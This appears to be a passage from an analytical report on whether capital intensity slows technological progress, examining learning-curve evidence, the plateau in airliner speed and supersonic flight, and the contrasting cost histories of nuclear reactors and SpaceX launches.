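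The software estimates are uncertain. Hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods, and the 30 measured technologies cover less than 15% of US patents, so the highest rates are extrapolations. Centrality may be an effect of rapid improvement as well as a cause, since a technology that improves quickly may attract citations from inventors who want to build on it.

Singh and colleagues cite a finding by Magee and others that bears on the capital explanation. Performance kept improving exponentially in technologies whose yearly number of patents did not grow exponentially. If patents are a fair measure of effort, steady progress does not always need steeply rising effort, so it is less likely that rising costs must eventually stop progress.

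### What else could produce the correlation

Researchers can barely separate the effect of unit size from that of complexity with the existing data. Unit cost accounts for 77% of the variation in the number of parts, so a regression on both would estimate the effect of unit cost with about twice the standard error it would have if the two were uncorrelated. Researchers would need roughly four times as many technologies to regain the lost precision, and they have only a few dozen. Even a larger sample might not separate the two effects without measurements of how tightly the parts interact.

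Large energy technologies have more in common than their size. *A review of factors influencing the cost development of electricity generation technologies* identifies ten influences on cost, including regulation, the supply of suitable sites, the price of labor and materials, and knowledge borrowed from other industries. Several of these, such as the need to adapt a plant to its site, affect a dam or a reactor more than an appliance. A correlation between unit size and rate of improvement therefore includes the effects of these influences as well.

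The learning rates themselves may be wrong. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, objected that learning curves credit experience with savings that would have come anyway. The size of the error depends on how fast production grows. Suppose experience lowers cost with exponent b, progress elsewhere lowers it by a further h a year, and cumulative production grows at rate g. The logarithm of cost then falls by bg + h a year, and someone who ignores the outside progress will estimate an exponent of

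b + h/g

If the true learning rate is 10% and outside progress lowers costs by 3% a year, the estimated learning rate is about 27% when production grows at 10% a year and 16% when it grows at 30%.

This bias could create a false correlation with unit size only if small technologies received more outside help relative to their growth. Solar panels may well have, since Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, attribute much of their improvement to advances in the semiconductor industry. But small technologies also tend to spread faster, which makes g larger and the bias smaller. Nordhaus's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the size of published learning rates, but it doesn't show that the correlation is false. Ouassou and colleagues add that the uncertainty in a learning rate is often as large as the rate itself,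 and that a simple learning curve also attributes savings from research to experience.

The Second World War provides a rare test of whether production experience lowers prices, because governments ordered weapons to win the war and not because weapons had become cheap. Lafond and others studied this period and found, as Singh and colleagues report, that experience and a separate trend over time contributed about equally to the fall in prices. If the same were true elsewhere, a published learning rate of 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 11%. Our World in Data relies on the same study but makes the stronger claim that experience drove prices down.

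Comparisons also mix young and mature technologies. *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, by Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, found that the learning rate rose in 35 of 49 cases when a technology moved from its early phase into rapid growth, but the yearly fall in cost sped up in only 25 of 51. A technology's learning rate therefore depends partly on when it is measured, and a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that costs fall faster each year.

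### Unit size and capital intensity

None of the broad comparisons measures capital intensity, which can be high even when units are small. Solar panels, for example, come in small units and have one of the highest learning rates among energy technologies. But solar electricity is very capital intensive, because it needs no fuel and nearly all of its cost is the initial investment. Larger factories, which are themselves big investments, account for more than a third of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 2001 and 2012, according to a study that Wilson and colleagues cite.

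Large size isn't necessarily a handicap either. Wilson and colleagues examined cost overruns in 350 power projects and found that the risk rose with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and fossil-fuel plants but fell with size for solar and wind farms.

*The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1984) compared 37 products within the chemical industry and linked differences in the slopes of their learning curves to capital intensity and research spending. Learning was strong across the products, and it tracked cumulative output and cumulative investment rather than calendar time. Chemical makers sell by the ton from expensive plants, so heavy fixed investment didn't prevent them from learning. Some of their learning may have come from building new plants.

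A small amount of evidence on the return to attempts at improvement bears more directly on the capital hypothesis. Wilson and colleagues compared 15 research programs that the US Department of Energy funded between 1978 and 2000. Programs on technologies with cheaper units returned more economic benefit per dollar, and unit cost accounted for about half of the variation. Wilson and colleagues suggest that such technologies had more uses and fewer barriers to entering the market. If they are right, these programs returned more because their results were easier to sell, and the low cost of experiments may have contributed little.

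A better test would vary the unit size of a single technology. Remko Detz, who co-wrote the 41-technology study, described a possible case in an account by the University of Amsterdam. Makers of electrolyzers could mass-produce small cells and combine thousands of them into a gigawatt plant, or they could first design units of several megawatts each. If different companies took each route and published their costs, the comparison would hold the chemistry and much of the regulation constant.

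Until someone runs such a test, the correlation is only modest evidence about technologies outside the samples. It gives mild reason to expect that technologies with smaller units will get cheaper faster, but even when unit sizes differ a millionfold, about one comparison in four goes the other way. The figure of 1.5 points per tenfold increase in unit size can't be applied to AI, because it depends on measuring units in megawatts, and there is no agreed equivalent for a model or a training run. The unit in these studies is also a unit of output, not an attempt to improve the design. The learning rates and adoption speeds measure cost and use, so they are of almost no help in predicting how fast the best performance will rise.

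## Why did aircraft stop getting faster, and what kept improving?

Airliners stopped getting faster just below the speed of sound. Cruising speed rose by about 5% a year between the DC-3's entry into service in 1936 and the Boeing 707's in 1958. In MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the aeronautics professor Mark Drela gives cruising speeds of 525 knots for the 707 and 480 to 510 knots for later airliners, which makes them 3% to 9% slower.

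According to FEE's *Innovation for commercial flight has died off*, the speed record for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines has stood since 1976, when an American SR-71 reconnaissance plane set it. Ammous (2017), in *Slowdown*, adds that the aircraft then in operation could not match the old records, and that scheduled flights took longer than they once had. The SR-71 cruised at three times the speed of sound for decades, so faster flight was clearly physically possible, and the question is why airlines never bought anything like it.

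### Two supersonic airliners and one that never flew

In 1959 a British government committee estimated that airlines might buy between 150 and 500 supersonic airliners. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in a 1962 treaty that had no provision for either country to withdraw. Airlines began taking options in June 1963, expecting the first deliveries in 1968, according to AirVectors' history of the program. Concorde first flew in March 1969 and did not carry paying passengers until 1976. By 1973 spending had reached about five times the original estimate of £150 million to £170 million. Flight testing took more than 5,000 hours, over three times as many as the Boeing 747 needed.

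Only British Airways and Air France operated Concorde regularly, with seven aircraft each, and they retired it in 2003. Recovering £800 million from 14 sales would have required £57 million per aircraft, compared with £1.6 million if the makers had sold 500. Low sales also limited what the makers could learn from production. They built 20 Concordes, including prototypes. At a 20% learning rate, the five-hundredth would have cost a little over a third as much as the twentieth.

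The United States announced its own program in June 1963, the day after Pan Am reserved six Concordes. Boeing's design, the 2707, was meant to fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. According to Cegłowski on Idle Words, Boeing's best engineers worked on the 2707 while the B team designed the 747, a stopgap that would carry freight once passengers had moved to supersonic airliners. Congress cancelled funding for the 2707 in 1971. The Soviet Union put its Tu-144 into service, but it was loud and unreliable and mostly carried freight.

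### Drag, heat and the price of an hour

Near the speed of sound, air can no longer move smoothly out of an aircraft's way, and the shock waves that form add a great deal of drag. Engineers summarize the effect in the ratio of lift to drag, L/D. In level flight the lift equals the aircraft's weight W, so the engines must supply a thrust of

W/(L/D)

The lift-to-drag ratio is about 17 for a 747 and about 7 for Concorde at twice the speed of sound, so each tonne of Concorde needed about 2.4 times as much thrust. Passengers and cargo could also make up only 6% of Concorde's total weight, compared with 20% for the 747. Together, these differences meant that Concorde needed about eight times as much thrust per tonne of passengers and cargo. Jet engines use fuel more efficiently at high speed, which offsets part of this, but supersonic travel still takes about five to seven times as much fuel as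 ordinary flight. Concorde had so little spare range that it could not have crossed the Atlantic with 2% less.

Speed also heats the aircraft. Air that comes to rest against its surface reaches a temperature of

T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At cruising altitude, T is about 217 K, or −56°C. The formula gives −25°C at Mach 0.85, where ordinary airliners fly, 117°C at Mach 2 and 334°C at Mach 3. A passenger on Concorde's last flight noticed that the windows felt warm, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). Concorde's designers chose Mach 2 because ordinary aluminum alloys could survive it. A Mach 3 airliner would have needed titanium and other unfamiliar materials.

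Drag and heat make faster flight expensive but not impossible, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much passengers value an hour. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate that flying about 15% slower would cut fuel use by 5 to 7% and add about 50 minutes to an Atlantic crossing. Suppose the fuel for one passenger costs $100. Slowing down would then save $5 to $7, so airlines now pay $6 to $8.40 in fuel for each hour they save by flying at the usual speed. A supersonic crossing would save about three and a half hours and use $400 to $600 more fuel, or $114 to $171 per hour saved. Each hour saved therefore costs roughly twenty times as much in fuel beyond the speed of sound as just below it, and this ratio doesn't depend on the assumed $100. The difference explains much of why airliners have not become faster.

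Fuel is also only part of the cost. Concorde tickets eventually cost about $20,000 in 2016 dollars, and each flight had 100 seats to fill, according to Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* Boom is developing a successor to Concorde, so it has an interest in blaming the plane's economics on an outdated design, but the fares still suggest that the market was small.

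Drela considers fuel economy the main cause of the plateau. Modern engines send most of their air around the turbine instead of through it, and they work best at somewhat lower speeds. A slower airplane's wings also need less sweep, so they can be smaller, lighter and cheaper. But expensive oil can't have started the plateau, because it began with the 707, which entered service fifteen years before the oil crisis of 1973.

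### Sonic booms and the ban

People on the ground hear a supersonic aircraft's shock waves as a boom. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance by having military aircraft make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026), the test lastingly damaged the prospects of supersonic travel over the United States. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the country. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) says the agency chose a speed limit because operators could not yet monitor and control booms well enough, and researchers had been unable to identify an acceptable level of noise. Many other countries also adopted bans.

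The economist Eli Dourado blames the ban on supersonic flight over land for the end of progress. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *End Speed Limits on Aircraft* (2023), he argues that the ban made small supersonic aircraft essentially illegal, because they need to fly shorter routes over land, and so ended the cycle of building, learning and building again. Dourado and Hammond, in *Make America Boom Again*, had proposed replacing it with a daytime noise limit of 85 to 90 decibels, about as loud as a lawnmower. Dourado's argument is close to the capital argument, since a supersonic business jet would have been a much cheaper attempt than Concorde.

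Dourado also calculates that airliners would now fly at Mach 4 if transatlantic speeds had kept rising as they did between 1939 and the mid-1970s. That baseline is generous, because all of the increase after 1958 came from Concorde, which depended on subsidies. Ordinary airliners had stopped getting faster fifteen years before the ban, and Congress gave up on the 2707 two years before it. Concorde could still fly at full speed over the oceans under the ban, but it attracted only two airlines.

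Fighter aircraft are a useful comparison because air forces did not depend on ticket sales and the civil ban did not apply to them. The American F-104 could reach Mach 2 in 1958, while the F-35, which the United States still buys, reaches Mach 1.6. Air forces spent heavily on several generations of relatively small supersonic aircraft, but came to care more about qualities such as stealth and sensors. Dourado could reply that nobody was asking fighter designers for quiet, economical supersonic cruising, but heavy spending and repeated attempts still did not produce ever faster aircraft once the buyers wanted something else.

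The ban still mattered because it removed most of the routes on which a supersonic airliner could save time. Fewer routes meant fewer potential sales, so manufacturers would have had to spread development costs over fewer aircraft.

### The cost of a new airliner

Airliners have become much more expensive to develop. Boeing spent $186 million developing the 707, according to *A cycle of misery*, an essay on the airliner business, when the whole company was worth $150 million. When it began the 747 in 1965, Boeing was worth $375 million, less than a third of what it went on to spend on the aircraft. After inflation, the 747 cost roughly five times as much to develop as the 707. The 777, from the 1990s, cost an estimated $12 billion to $14 billion, and overruns can now push the cost of developing a new airliner to $20 billion or $30 billion.

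Few companies survived this. Around 1960, Boeing, Douglas, Lockheed and Convair were selling American airliners. By the mid-1990s only Boeing and McDonnell Douglas remained, and McDonnell Douglas agreed to a takeover by Boeing soon after losing a major fighter competition in November 1996, as Air & Space's *Why We Don't Have an SST* recounts. Boeing and Europe's Airbus now make nearly all of the world's large airliners. Even they can lose money on a new model. Airbus did not earn back its investment in the A380, the largest airliner of all, which Howarth (2025) discusses in *CSI EU*. The usual explanation is cost overruns and delays, along with the arrival of more efficient aircraft and airlines' move toward direct flights.

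High development costs alone don't explain when airliners stopped getting faster, though. Airliners were still getting faster when Boeing risked more than its entire value on the 707, which was about twice as fast as the Stratocruiser. The industry then raised far more money for the 747 and the 777, which offered size and efficiency instead of speed.

Boeing got another chance to develop a supersonic airliner in the 1990s, when NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, was funding research on one. According to Air & Space, Boeing concluded that the aircraft would have to be as quiet and economical as the best subsonic ones, which was impossible. NASA had no other industrial partner and ended the program. Development would have been costly, but Boeing's stated objection was that the finished aircraft could not compete.

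### What kept improving

Airlines wanted cheap, safe seats, and the industry kept getting better at providing them. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, measured the fuel use of new jets. Arnold Barnett and a colleague at MIT calculated the risk of death per boarding, and the UN's civil aviation agency counts passengers.

| Measure | Period | Change | Average change per year |
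|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel a new jet burns to carry a given load a given distance | 1970 to 2019 | down 41% | −1.1% |
| Deaths per passenger boarding, worldwide | 1968–77 to 2018–22 | from 1 in 350,000 to 1 in 13.7 million | −7.5% |
| Average US fare, after inflation | about 1980 to 2010 | down about 50% | −2.3% |
| Passengers per year, worldwide | 1970 to 2019 | from 310 million to 4.5 billion | +5.6% |

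The risk of death halved about every nine years, a faster improvement than cruising speed ever had. Fuel efficiency improved more slowly, but the savings over half a century were large. Better aircraft explain only part of the fall in fares. The United States stopped regulating fares in 1978, which probably lowered them more than technology did, and airlines also fitted more seats into the same space.

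Wright's 1936 data showed that aircraft cost less to build as manufacturers made more of them, and later units of a given model still tend to cost less than early ones. But a new model can start at a much higher cost than the last. *The Jetmakers*, a history of the American industry, concludes that costs rose despite the learning curve, to more than double the level expected from production alone. An industry can therefore steadily reduce the cost of building each model while its products become more expensive from one generation to the next.

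### Supersonic flight in 2025 and 2026

The American government is now removing the ban, which will partly test Dourado's argument. An executive order of June 2025 told the FAA to replace the speed limit with a noise standard by June 2027. In June 2026 the agency proposed to allow supersonic flight over land if the boom's pressure at ground level is no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of Concorde's. The Senate had not yet acted on a related bill, according to *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Weitering, 2026).

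Even a loud aircraft can meet that limit if it flies slowly enough. Sound travels at about 340 meters a second near the ground but only 295 in the cold air at cruising altitude, so shock waves bend upward as they descend into warmer air. In still air, the boom from an aircraft flying below about Mach 1.15 (340/295) never reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic's small demonstrator, the XB-1, has flown this way. But Mach 1.15 is only about a third faster than an ordinary airliner, so passengers would save much less time than they did on Concorde.

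NASA is trying to soften the sonic boom with an experimental aircraft, the X-59. *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that it first broke the sound barrier on June 5, 2026. By late October it had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026). NASA plans to measure the aircraft's noise next, and eventually to test how communities react to it.

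Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 people at Mach 1.7. The company has 130 orders and pre-orders, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026), but it has had trouble getting an engine. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to join, so Boom is developing its own. Kardoudi's *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports that Boom ran the engine's core for the first time in November 2026. Boom will first sell the core in a 42-megawatt gas turbine for AI data centers, which should bring in money and show whether the design is reliable. Boom had aimed to launch Overture by 2029, but the chief executive of United, one of Boom's customers, said in October that it would miss that date, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

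Relaxing the rules has not been enough so far. The large engine makers have money and experience, so their refusals suggest that they expected too few sales to recover the cost of development. Boom's pre-orders are some evidence of demand, but weak evidence, because a pre-order commits an airline to much less than a purchase does. A smaller company is now paying for the engine partly by finding other customers for it, which suggests that development cost is an obstacle even when the regulator is helpful.

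### Was capital the cause?

Concorde was close to an experiment in whether airlines would want a supersonic airliner if governments paid to develop it. Britain and France funded its development, their two airlines never had to earn that money back, and those airlines got the last unsold aircraft for a token price. The fleet still never grew beyond fourteen. Even with development costs covered, fuel, noise and the small number of people willing to pay for a faster flight were enough to keep most airlines away.

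High development costs made that weak market decisive. Suppose a new airliner costs $20 billion to develop and each one sells for $40 million more than it costs to build. Its maker must sell 500 to break even, before interest. If it sold only 130, it would need to make $154 million above the building cost on each. If development cost $20 million instead, $154,000 on each of those 130 sales would cover it, and a company could serve the few passengers in a hurry, learn from its mistakes and try again. Supersonic airliners never had a second generation, which might have been quieter or cheaper.

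Capital intensity therefore probably had little effect on when airliners stopped getting faster, but a considerable effect on how long the plateau has lasted. The case supports only a weak version of the capital hypothesis, in which high fixed costs stop progress when buyers don't much want the next improvement. When airlines did want an improvement, such as better fuel efficiency, manufacturers kept paying for it even though each new aircraft cost billions to develop.

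## Why did nuclear power grow more expensive while rocket launches grew cheaper?

Building a nuclear power station takes billions of dollars, and so did developing the Space Shuttle. But reactors in the United States and France became several times more expensive to build between the 1970s and the 1990s, while the price of sending a kilogram into orbit has fallen steeply since 2010. The size of the investment alone therefore doesn't determine how an industry's costs change.

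This section compares costs, not peak performance. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy is one of the cheapest rockets per kilogram launched, but it lifts only about half as much as the Saturn V, which last flew in 1973.

Most studies of reactors use the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost per kilowatt of capacity if it were built overnight and so accrued no interest. At 7% interest, financing adds about 19% to the overnight cost if spending is spread evenly over five years, and about 43% if it is spread evenly over ten.

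### France's reactors

France built 58 pressurized-water reactors from 1971 to 1999 under conditions few other countries could match. A single state utility, EDF, ordered them in batches and managed the construction, and regulation was stable. Even so, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) found that the cost per kilowatt rose about 3.5-fold after adjusting for inflation. The average construction time doubled from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last.

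Grubler called this negative learning. EDF had not published the cost of individual reactors, so he calculated the cost per unit of capacity by dividing each year's construction spending by an estimate of the capacity built that year. The result depends on how spending is assumed to be spread over the life of a project. He tried 24 combinations of data and assumptions and found that the cost rose between 3-fold and 4.2-fold.

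Grubler mainly blames design changes for the rising costs. EDF first built 34 reactors of 900 megawatts under license from the American company Westinghouse. It then moved to 1,300 megawatts for economies of scale, replaced American components with French ones, and finished with four 1,500-megawatt reactors of an all-French design, the N4. Planners had also expected France to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. EDF had ordered too many reactors, and it stretched out construction to keep its workforce together.

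The later designs were safer, but Grubler infers that safety added little to the cost, since it was never the main reason for the changes. That inference is weak because a feature can be expensive whatever the reason for adopting it.

Better data appeared in 2012, when France's national audit office published costs for pairs of reactors. *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) added engineering costs supplied by EDF. With these included, the overnight cost rose from €920 per kilowatt for two reactors finished in 1980 to €2,200 for two finished in 2000. Grubler probably overstated the increase, but costs still more than doubled.

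In the combined French and American data, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also found that experience lowered costs only when the same architect-engineer, the firm that manages a plant's design and construction, built the same reactor model again. They put the saving on the second unit at 12.4%, which is slightly too high. In their calculation, cost falls by 0.124% for each 1% increase in experience, so doubling experience saves about 8%. Experience with other models did not lower costs, and it lengthened construction.

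French builders seem to have learned from repetition, but EDF kept changing the reactor design. Shangwei Liu, a researcher at Harvard, likewise writes in *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power* that French costs stayed stable within each design and jumped when EDF switched to a new one.

The next design, the 1,600-megawatt EPR, was worse. The first one in France, at Flamanville, was supposed to cost €3.3 billion. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (Kleidon and Lesch, 2024), which argues against nuclear power, gives a final cost of €23 billion and a delay of eleven years. The €23 billion includes interest, which exaggerates the overrun, but the overrun would be huge without it.

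### Are rising costs inherent to nuclear power?

Earlier studies had focused on France and the United States, and covered less than a third of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked. Costs had risen much more slowly in most countries than in the United States, and had fallen in South Korea.

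In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that overnight costs leave out interest, and therefore much of the added cost of slow construction. They also argued that the French audit had excluded €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs, and that the small demonstration reactors of the 1950s were irrelevant to modern ones. Only South Korea had falling costs in the modern era, and its figures came from the country's own nuclear utility and were not independently audited.

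Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused several things, including the trend in actual costs and the gap between a project's estimated and final costs. That distinction is sound, because a plant can run far over budget and still cost less than the one before.

The two sides disagree less about the data than their tone suggests. Koomey and colleagues are right that costs rose almost everywhere after 1970. But accurate data showing that costs fell in even one country would be enough to prove that the rise was not inevitable, so the argument depends heavily on South Korea and, more recently, China.

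### Why American reactors became so expensive

American reactors had the steepest cost increase. In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's data, their overnight cost rose fourteenfold, from €600 per kilowatt for a reactor finished in 1972 to €8,500 for one finished in 1989. Costs also varied widely within a single year, with two reactors finished in 1986 costing €2,000 and €6,250 per kilowatt.

Repeating a design did not prevent nuclear costs from rising. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined the four standard American designs with more than 8 gigawatts of capacity. Costs rose for all four as utilities built more plants, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

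This result and the saving that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found can both be correct, even though they seem to conflict. Eash-Gates and colleagues plotted raw costs, whereas the other study separated the effect of experience from changes over time. A saving of 8% or 12% per doubling would not show up in raw costs if everything else was becoming more expensive much faster. Two plants with the same reactor could also have different builders, buildings and sites.

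Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, accounted for 72% of the rise in the cost of one common type of nuclear plant between 1976 and 1987. The reactor hardware contributed much less.

The direct cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material from escaping, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. In one model, research and redesign account for about 30% of the increase, and changes in how people worked on site account for about 70%. That 70% includes about 30 percentage points from safety procedures that interfered with work and about 40 from other causes of low productivity. In one survey, skilled workers were unproductive for three quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked materials or tools or because crews got in each other's way.

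These percentages cover only the containment building, whose direct cost was 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant, and they depend on the researchers' judgment about what caused each change. Safety rules also influenced some of what the researchers counted as redesign, so 30% probably understates the full effect of regulation.

The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 made regulation much stricter. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports from Lovering's data that reactors under construction at the time had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones. Builders often had to tear out and redo finished work. Pielke concludes that the cost increase was a policy choice.

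However, the factor of 2.8 also includes the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's estimates imply that the accident lengthened American construction times by about 31%, and that this delay raised overnight costs by 34% to 69%, depending on the model. The industry was already in trouble. Koomey and colleagues note that utilities made 40% of their cancellations before the accident.

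| Source and what it covers | Regulation | Site labor | Design changes and lost standardization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grubler: France | Small effect | No estimate | Main cause |
| Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel: France and the United States | US costs up 34% to 69% through delays after Three Mile Island | No estimate | Second unit of a model 12.4% cheaper if the builder is the same |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues: US containment buildings | About 30% of the increase | About 40% | About 30%, for research and redesign |
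| Pielke: mainly the United States | Best-documented cause, with costs 2.8 times as high | Falling productivity, partly due to regulation | Important, but no estimate |

### South Korea and China

South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. According to Pielke, two reactors begun in 1997 cost $1,690. One state-owned company had built a single standard design in series. Changing the design raised costs, even in the country with the best record. The next, larger model cost $1,762 to $2,061 and took 72 to 79 months to build instead of 50 to 58, partly because of a scandal over certificates for parts.

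China has the largest recent nuclear program. Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* counts 112 Chinese reactors in operation, under construction or approved in spring 2026. In *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (2025), Liu, He and colleagues found that overnight construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have been roughly stable since. Pielke compares two extreme cases from the same data, plants at $5,180 and about $1,300 per kilowatt. The 75% fall between them describes the whole record less well than the finding by Liu, He and colleagues.

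Nobody has audited these costs either. Liu collected them from news reports, yearbooks and environmental assessments, and removed interest using an assumed rate of 3.5%.

Liu's explanation is that China replaced imports with its own products. Some Chinese components cost half as much as foreign ones, and plants with more domestic content were cheaper. He found little sign that builders learned from repetition. For one of the two main Chinese designs, the learning rate was not statistically significant. For the other, he could not separate the effect of learning from the effects of switching to domestic suppliers and building up to six units on one site.

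The share of domestic content and experience rose together, so it is hard to be sure which lowered costs. Still, Liu's account fits the timing. Replacing an expensive import with a cheap local part saves money only once, so costs would fall and then level off, as they did. Liu and colleagues also credit stable regulation, cheap state loans and a large, growing market, but don't estimate how much each contributed.

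China also went far over budget on a new design, although it usually builds reactors in five or six years, about half as long as France or the United States takes. Two EPRs at Taishan, the same model as Flamanville's, were initially budgeted at about 50 billion yuan and cost 85 billion, an overrun of 70%.

### The falling price of a launch

Comparisons of launch costs can mislead because some figures are what a government spent and others are what a company charges. In 2018 Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, compared the Space Shuttle with SpaceX's rockets. He counted everything NASA had spent on the Shuttle, including development, which came to about $1.5 billion per flight, but used list prices for SpaceX.

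| Vehicle | Basis (2018 dollars) | Cost or price per launch | Maximum load to low orbit | Per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | All program spending divided by flights | $1.7 billion | 27,500 kg | $63,000 |
| Space Shuttle | NASA's usual figure per mission, without development | $520 million | 27,500 kg | $19,000 |
| Falcon 9 | List price, booster recovered | $62 million | about 17,500 kg | $3,500 |
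| Falcon Heavy | Price with no boosters recovered | $150 million | 63,800 kg | $2,400 |

The table adjusts the Shuttle's costs for inflation. It also corrects the figures that Jones and many others gave for the Falcon 9 ($2,720 per kilogram) and the Falcon Heavy ($1,400). Those figures come from dividing the price of a launch that recovers its boosters by a load that the rocket can carry only if it doesn't recover them.

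Launching a kilogram on the Falcon 9 therefore costs about an eighteenth of what it cost on the Shuttle if development costs are included, and a little under a fifth if they aren't. The first comparison is fairer, since a private company's prices have to cover its development costs too. But the Shuttle also carried a crew of up to seven and could serve as a laboratory, so its cost covered more than freight. Jones put the average cost for all launches from 1970 to 2000 at about $18,500 per kilogram, with no lasting decline over that period.

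SpaceX's prices also differ from its costs. The Falcon 9's list price was about $70 million in 2024, only about 10% less than in 2018 after adjusting for inflation, although by then the company was using each booster many more times. SpaceX seems to have kept most of the later savings rather than passing them on to its customers.

### What SpaceX did differently

Reuse alone does not explain the difference, because the Shuttle was reusable too. Technicians had to inspect thousands of heat-resistant tiles and overhaul the engines between flights. NASA had justified the Shuttle with forecasts of dozens of flights a year, but never flew it more than nine times in a year. If the staff and facilities for such a program cost $3 billion a year regardless of how often it flies, they add $600 million to each launch at five flights a year and $60 million at fifty.

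SpaceX recovers the Falcon 9's booster, the large first stage, but discards the upper stage. A booster that must save fuel for landing can't lift as much. Musk said in 2020 that reuse reduced the payload by less than 40% and that recovering and refurbishing a booster added less than 10% to costs, so SpaceX broke even on a booster's second flight. Tory Bruno, then head of the rival United Launch Alliance, estimated that his company would need about ten flights per booster to break even. By August 2025 one Falcon 9 booster had flown thirty times, so reuse saves money by either estimate.

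SpaceX also built one kind of engine many times. A Falcon 9 has nine Merlin engines on its booster and a modified Merlin on its upper stage, and the Falcon Heavy uses the same engines on three boosters joined together. A hundred new Falcon 9s would need a thousand Merlins, whereas NASA flew only 46 main engines in the Shuttle's thirty years. SpaceX makes fewer boosters because it reuses them, but each launch still needs a new upper stage, and the Falcon 9 flew 132 times in 2024.

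SpaceX could risk failures while developing its rockets. The first three launches of its small Falcon 1 failed before the fourth reached orbit in 2008. When the company later taught boosters to land, it practiced on rockets that customers had already paid for. Each booster had finished its job before it tried to land, and any other company would have thrown it away. NASA could not experiment in this way with the Shuttle, which carried people on its first flight. Two of the five orbiters were lost in accidents that killed fourteen astronauts, and each accident stopped Shuttle flights for more than two years.

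### Starship

SpaceX is developing Starship, a much larger rocket meant to be fully reusable and to carry at least 100 tonnes. Musk has said that a flight could eventually cost less than $10 million. A $10 million flight carrying 100 tonnes would cost $100 per kilogram, about a thirty-fifth of the Falcon 9's price.

Starship's achievements so far are more modest. In eleven test flights up to October 2025, SpaceX caught a returning booster with the launch tower three times, flew two boosters twice and released dummy satellites. It also lost several upper stages, and another exploded on a test stand in June 2025. None of the eleven flights carried a paying customer's satellite, and SpaceX had not reused an upper stage. Flights in 2026 may have gone further, but the $100 figure can't be confirmed until SpaceX flies real cargo routinely and discloses what those flights cost.

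### Repetition, speed and the amount of capital

How much capital an industry needs explains little about why its costs rise or fall. Reactors needed billions of dollars in every country, yet their costs rose fourteenfold in the United States, more than doubled in France and fell by about half in South Korea and China. The Shuttle and the Falcon 9 did much the same job at very different prices.

Repetition is a better explanation, but an incomplete one, because it seems to prevent cost increases more reliably than it lowers costs. American utilities repeated four designs and paid more each time. China has built dozens of similar reactors, and its costs have stayed level. Russia has launched Soyuz-family rockets well over a thousand times without a fall in price close to the Falcon 9's.

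Changing a design between copies is riskier than repeating it. New designs made French reactors more expensive but American rockets cheaper. The difference may come from how quickly each industry could test its designs. EDF began building all four N4 reactors before the first one produced any power, so it could not use what it learned from operating one to improve the others. An N4 took ten and a half years to build on average. In the ten and a half years after its first flight, the Falcon 9 flew about a hundred times, and SpaceX learned to land boosters and flew one of them seven times.

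Capital still matters because it affects how quickly and how often anyone can try. NASA found in 2011 that SpaceX had developed the Falcon 9 for about $300 million. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, enough for more than a hundred such programs. A company can abandon a $300 million rocket that doesn't work, but the owner of a half-built reactor usually keeps paying. This supports the version of the capital hypothesis based on the cost of each attempt, and counts against the simpler idea that expensive industries stagnate.

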